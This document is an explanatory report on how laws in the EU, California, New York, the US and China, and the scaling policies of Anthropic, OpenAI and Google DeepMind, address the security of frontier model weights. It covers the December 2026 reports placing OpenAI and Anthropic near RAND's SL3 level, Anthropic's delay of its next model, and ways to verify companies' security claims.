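No US law sets a minimum level of security for a commercial model's weights. California requires large developers to publish a description of their protections and follow it. The EU requires "adequate" protection, and a voluntary code explains what that involves. Company policies are stricter in some respects, but companies can rewrite them. In early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop organised criminals and insiders but not leading states.

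Older laws deal mainly with people who steal files, as in Linwei Ding's case. They also give companies some reason to protect their files, because US law treats information as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Newer laws put duties on developers.

| Law | Developers it covers | Main duty on weights | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | anyone offering a model with "systemic risk" in the EU | adequate cybersecurity for the model and the equipment that holds it | the European Commission's AI Office |
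| California's SB 53 | frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | publish and follow a plan that covers unreleased weights | the state's attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | broadly the same companies | publish safety protocols and report incidents | a new state office and the attorney general, from 2027 |

Both the EU and California identify powerful models by the amount of computation used in training. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while California's threshold is 10²⁶. At six operations per weight per token, training the trillion-parameter example on 30 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above both thresholds. If the model used only a tenth of its weights for each token, its file would be the same size, but training would take 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but well below California's.

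### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act doesn't define adequate cybersecurity, so the Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to fill in the details. The code is optional, and developers can show they comply with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

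ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says the code covers a model's whole lifecycle and aims to prevent unauthorised release, access and theft. Each signatory must name the attackers its security should stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. That is close to RAND's definition of SL3. A draft from March 2025 named SL3 as the minimum, but the final version leaves out RAND's scale.

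The code also lists specific measures for weights that the developer hasn't published. A signatory should:

- keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory
- use confidential computing where it is available and appropriate
- give access only to people and programs that need it, and review those permissions at least every six months
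- run background checks on staff who could get access
- check training data for signs of tampering.

A signatory can replace a measure with another that achieves the same aim. The register may be the hardest measure to meet for a developer that rents its machines. Amazon, for example, keeps copies of Claude in accounts that Anthropic can't enter, so Anthropic would need Amazon's help to list every machine that holds one.

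These duties end when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. They also don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This exemption makes sense, since a thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but it means a closed model can lose its protection under the code when a more capable open model is released.

The AI Office depends heavily on what developers tell it. BCLP, a law firm, notes that signatories to the code must send the Office a report on each model before release and notify it of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Theft of weights is such a breach under the code. Signatories also write a safety framework, but the code requires only a "high-level description" of their measures (quoted in METR, 2025).

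The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026. They include demanding information, getting access to a model and ordering its recall. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code calls for outside security reviews where appropriate, but it doesn't provide for government inspections of data centres.

### California and New York

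SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights from being changed or transferred by anyone inside or outside the company, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The developer must update this description at least once a year. "Unreleased" presumably refers to the weights rather than the model, so the requirement would also cover a closed model that customers already use.

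Under SB 53, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own plan. That is a small sum for companies that spend billions on computing. The law sets no minimum standard for the plan, so a developer that honestly publishes weak protections and keeps to them has complied. Greater transparency is one of the law's aims, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), but developers can redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Some redaction is reasonable, because full details of the defences would help an attacker.

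The rules for reporting incidents have a bigger gap. California counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a model and used it for research, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under this rule. The EU's code would require a report if the developer knew about the theft.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that government agencies should be able to set and enforce minimum safety measures for companies. ARI preferred New York's RAISE Act. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections and to report any theft of weights that clearly raised the risk of serious harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

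Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

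A 2026 executive order told federal agencies to create a framework for developers to give the government access to powerful models before release. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* describes the framework as voluntary. It does not cover how developers should guard their files.

### Rules on where weights may go

The US came closest to regulating where weights are stored in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Commerce Department announced export controls on closed weights from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries. Companies based in the US or 18 allied countries could have avoided many of the licences by meeting security conditions for storing the weights abroad. The rule exempted open weights and closed models no more powerful than the best open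 ones.

This would have greatly affected developers that serve models from cloud regions around the world, since each overseas copy is an export. But on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. It called the rule burdensome and bad for relations with other countries.

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, even those in the US, from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fortune (2026). About two weeks later it relaxed the controls, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5. Limiting who can query the models can reduce misuse and distillation, but the order didn't require Anthropic to protect the weights any better.

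China's draft rules of October 2026 take nearly the opposite approach. AsiaOne reported that month that the rules would restrict deploying certain models overseas but wouldn't cover foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. A Chinese company could therefore serve foreign customers from servers in China, but it might need a licence to put the same weights in a data centre in Singapore. Technology already released as open source would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

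Location rules can reduce the number of places a thief might find a copy. They do little to protect domestic copies unless they also set security conditions, as the withdrawn US rule did.

### Three company policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each promise stronger security as their models become more dangerous, but they describe it differently.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
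|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Version compared | July 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| How it describes security | the case a developer should be able to make | broad types of control | RAND's levels |
| If a model could help people make biological weapons | ASL-3 protections or better | its "High" standard | about SL2 |
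| If a model could automate AI research | ambitious security research and close internal monitoring | stop development until it has defined a "Critical" standard | about SL4 |

Google's policy is the easiest to compare with other companies' because anyone can look up which attackers SL2 or SL4 should stop. OpenAI's "High" standard includes access management, supply-chain security and regular audits by outside firms, but you can't tell from the name which attackers these controls would stop. OpenAI makes the firmest promise about the most dangerous models, which is to stop development, but it would decide for itself when a model had become that dangerous and which protections were good enough to continue.

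Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic promises from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, it recommends that developers have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic's own plan for such a model is to fund "moonshot" projects to find new defences against the best-resourced attackers, and to use AI to search complete logs of its development work for signs of theft or sabotage, but it doesn't promise to reach SL4.

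Anthropic's reason is that one careful developer can't make the world safe. It says that if it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't show that catastrophic risks are contained. It makes a similar promise for the case where all its close competitors have strong protections and it has fallen behind them.

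The other two policies have comparable conditions. OpenAI may loosen its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards, though it would have to announce this publicly. Google wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that following it might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protocols. Such conditions are understandable for competing companies, but they make all three policies weakest when competition is most intense.

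Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* argues that when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it abandoned the principle of not building what it can't confidently make safe. The article accepts the logic of the change but treats it as an admission that voluntary commitments won't work. Anthropic's policy partly supports this view, since it says the best solution is probably for outside bodies to judge every frontier developer's safety case.

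### Why Anthropic dropped its list of controls

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed required controls for each AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic made its ASL-3 requirements less specific in October 2024, and in 2026 it stopped writing lists for future levels, calling such lists "overly rigid". Under the current approach, a developer should choose protections that suit the situation and argue that named kinds of attacker are unlikely to succeed against them. Anthropic still uses ASL-3 as a label for its current protections.

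It has a point, since a list from 2023 would probably have barely covered AI agents that inherit an engineer's permissions. But an auditor can check a list much more easily than an argument, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good protection. RAND's catalogue of SL3 controls suggests a sensible compromise, in which the developer makes its overall case and also reports which of the standard controls it uses.

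In May 2025, Anthropic changed its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working under pressure from a state, from the attackers it expects to stop. Previously, it had excluded insiders under state pressure only if they were highly sophisticated. Anthropic argued that the main danger from models at that level was large numbers of people getting help with biological weapons, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft. It added that only a relatively small number of employees might be capable of stealing a model.

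This argument was stronger for the models of 2025 than it is for Anthropic's latest ones. A single state agency could do a lot of damage with a model that is very good at hacking, without sharing it with anyone. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) states that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also puts state attackers who combine several unknown software flaws out of scope. The report said that security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 wasn't good enough, and that no frontier developer met the necessary standard.

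Anthropic may also be getting closer to the point where its policy recommends SL4. In November the evaluation group METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly with AI's help, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This estimate doesn't establish that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, which applies to a doubling of progress in overall capabilities, and only if the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

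### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters couldn't independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah.

One expert, the former White House official Brianna Rosen, who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as Free Press Journal quotes her. Rosen is now research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to 聯合新聞網's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*. The institute campaigns for better security at AI data centres, so she has relevant knowledge but also a position to defend.

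Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems when making the assessments. Faisal reports this objection in a small technology publication, but other coverage leaves it out. Anthropic also said that defending against states would take more investment and cooperation with the government, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company published its own rating.

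If Anthropic is right about RAND's access, the ratings are less precise than they seem. An outsider can study public documents and interview staff, but can't confirm that a control works or count the exceptions to it. The two anonymous people may also have been describing the same assessments, in which case they aren't independent sources.

Anthropic itself provides better evidence that it isn't above SL3. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, and Anthropic doesn't claim to stop those with the best chance of reaching the weights. This admission deserves more trust than a claim to be secure, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. But it doesn't show how far below SL3 Anthropic might be, and the phrase "just below" depends entirely on assessments that outsiders can't read.

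The public evidence on OpenAI is thinner. It consists mainly of the Financial Times report, Rosen's judgement and general estimates, such as the one in *Closing the AI Security Gap* that frontier companies are at roughly SL3. The reported ratings don't cover Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers.

A single rating for a whole company also hides differences between its systems. A developer might protect its newest model at SL3 but keep an older one on weaker servers, and a thief would target the least protected copy worth stealing. The report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*.

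### Anthropic delays its next model

Four days before the ratings became public, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies need to slow down enough to proceed safely, but opposes a complete pause. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the delay of at least six weeks is meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and "the security guarding its model weights". Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

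Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, gives more detail about the security work:

- Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive models. It plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its methods as well as its weights.
- It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.
- It is replacing some outside software with its own, which Claude is helping to write.
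- It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others.

The restricted clusters could be the most important change. They sound like a step towards the isolated zones in the draft SL5 standard, but Anthropic hasn't said how many people can enter them, whether they have any outside connection or how much data can leave. A popular commercial model has to run on far more machines than a few special clusters are likely to contain, so the clusters are probably most useful for protecting unreleased models.

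Replacing outside software would reduce the risk of attacks like the one on LiteLLM. In October, security testers used flaws in other companies' products to get into Anthropic's Slack, which its staff use for internal messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, called this the scariest hack of that period. Messages aren't weights, but they can contain research ideas and help an intruder impersonate an employee. The replacements would have their own risks, though, because fewer outsiders will have checked them for flaws.

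The figure of 18,000 is hard to interpret. Amodei said it was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry, so it doesn't suggest that Anthropic was unusually careless. But he didn't say how many of the issues could have given an attacker access to the weights, or how many remain. If the search found 95% of all the flaws, about 950 are left. If it found 80%, about 4,500 are.

Anthropic could give outsiders a better idea of how many flaws remain unfound by having two teams search the same system separately. Suppose one team finds 1,000 flaws, the other finds 800, and 600 are on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about 60% of all the flaws, which gives a total of roughly 1,333. Together the teams found 1,200, leaving about 133. The true number remaining would probably be higher, because both teams are likely to miss the same difficult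 flaws.

The six-week delay is more convincing than a written promise because it sets Anthropic back against its competitors. Amodei called six weeks substantial, since leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But it is much shorter than the six to twelve months in RAND's plan for SL3, or the at least 18 months that one estimate gave for SL4. Some of the work started well before November, but six weeks isn't enough to turn an SL3 company into one that can resist attacks by states.

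Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It hasn't published a security test it must pass before training starts, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether it met its goal or just decided to go ahead.

### Who checks the companies' claims?

Amodei has acknowledged the problem with self-reports. In a September essay arguing for outside evaluators inside AI companies, he wrote that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

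Anthropic has started paying the consulting firm Accenture to provide independent evaluators. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, the company admits that pooled or government funding would be better, and no standards for the job exist yet. The evaluators were supposed to have the same kind of access as employees. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that both Anthropic and OpenAI have fallen short of this, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Broad access also makes weights harder to secure, because each evaluator who has it is another person a spy could recruit.

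The checks in Anthropic's scaling policy are also limited. Once a year, an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether they worked. Anthropic must commission an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. It must also commission one if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for it, but that review can be private. The reviewers must be experts in testing models for dangerous abilities, but they don't have to know how to test a data centre's security.

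California law doesn't necessarily make the scaling policy binding either, because Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Mowshowitz sees this as a sign that companies will write one version for the law and another "for real". A more innocent explanation is that the law defines catastrophic risk differently from the policy. Still, the framework, which the state can enforce, gets less attention than the scaling policy.

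A realistic attack by an independent team would provide stronger evidence than any of these reviews. The team could try to copy a harmless file that the developer protects in the same way as its weights. A successful attempt would prove that a route exists, while a failed one is harder to interpret, though several failures can be informative. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a company meets SL3, and that a good team would get through 60% of the time if the company doesn't meet it and 5% of the time if it does. One failed attack would raise the estimate that the company meets SL3 to about 70%, and three independent failures would raise it to about 93%.

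Amodei proposes a law that would require companies to assess their security before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would also carry out mandatory tests, and regulators could block a model whose risks were unacceptable. Congress would still have to decide how much security is enough, which no current law does. The testers would need staff who can simulate attacks on a data centre as well as evaluate a model.
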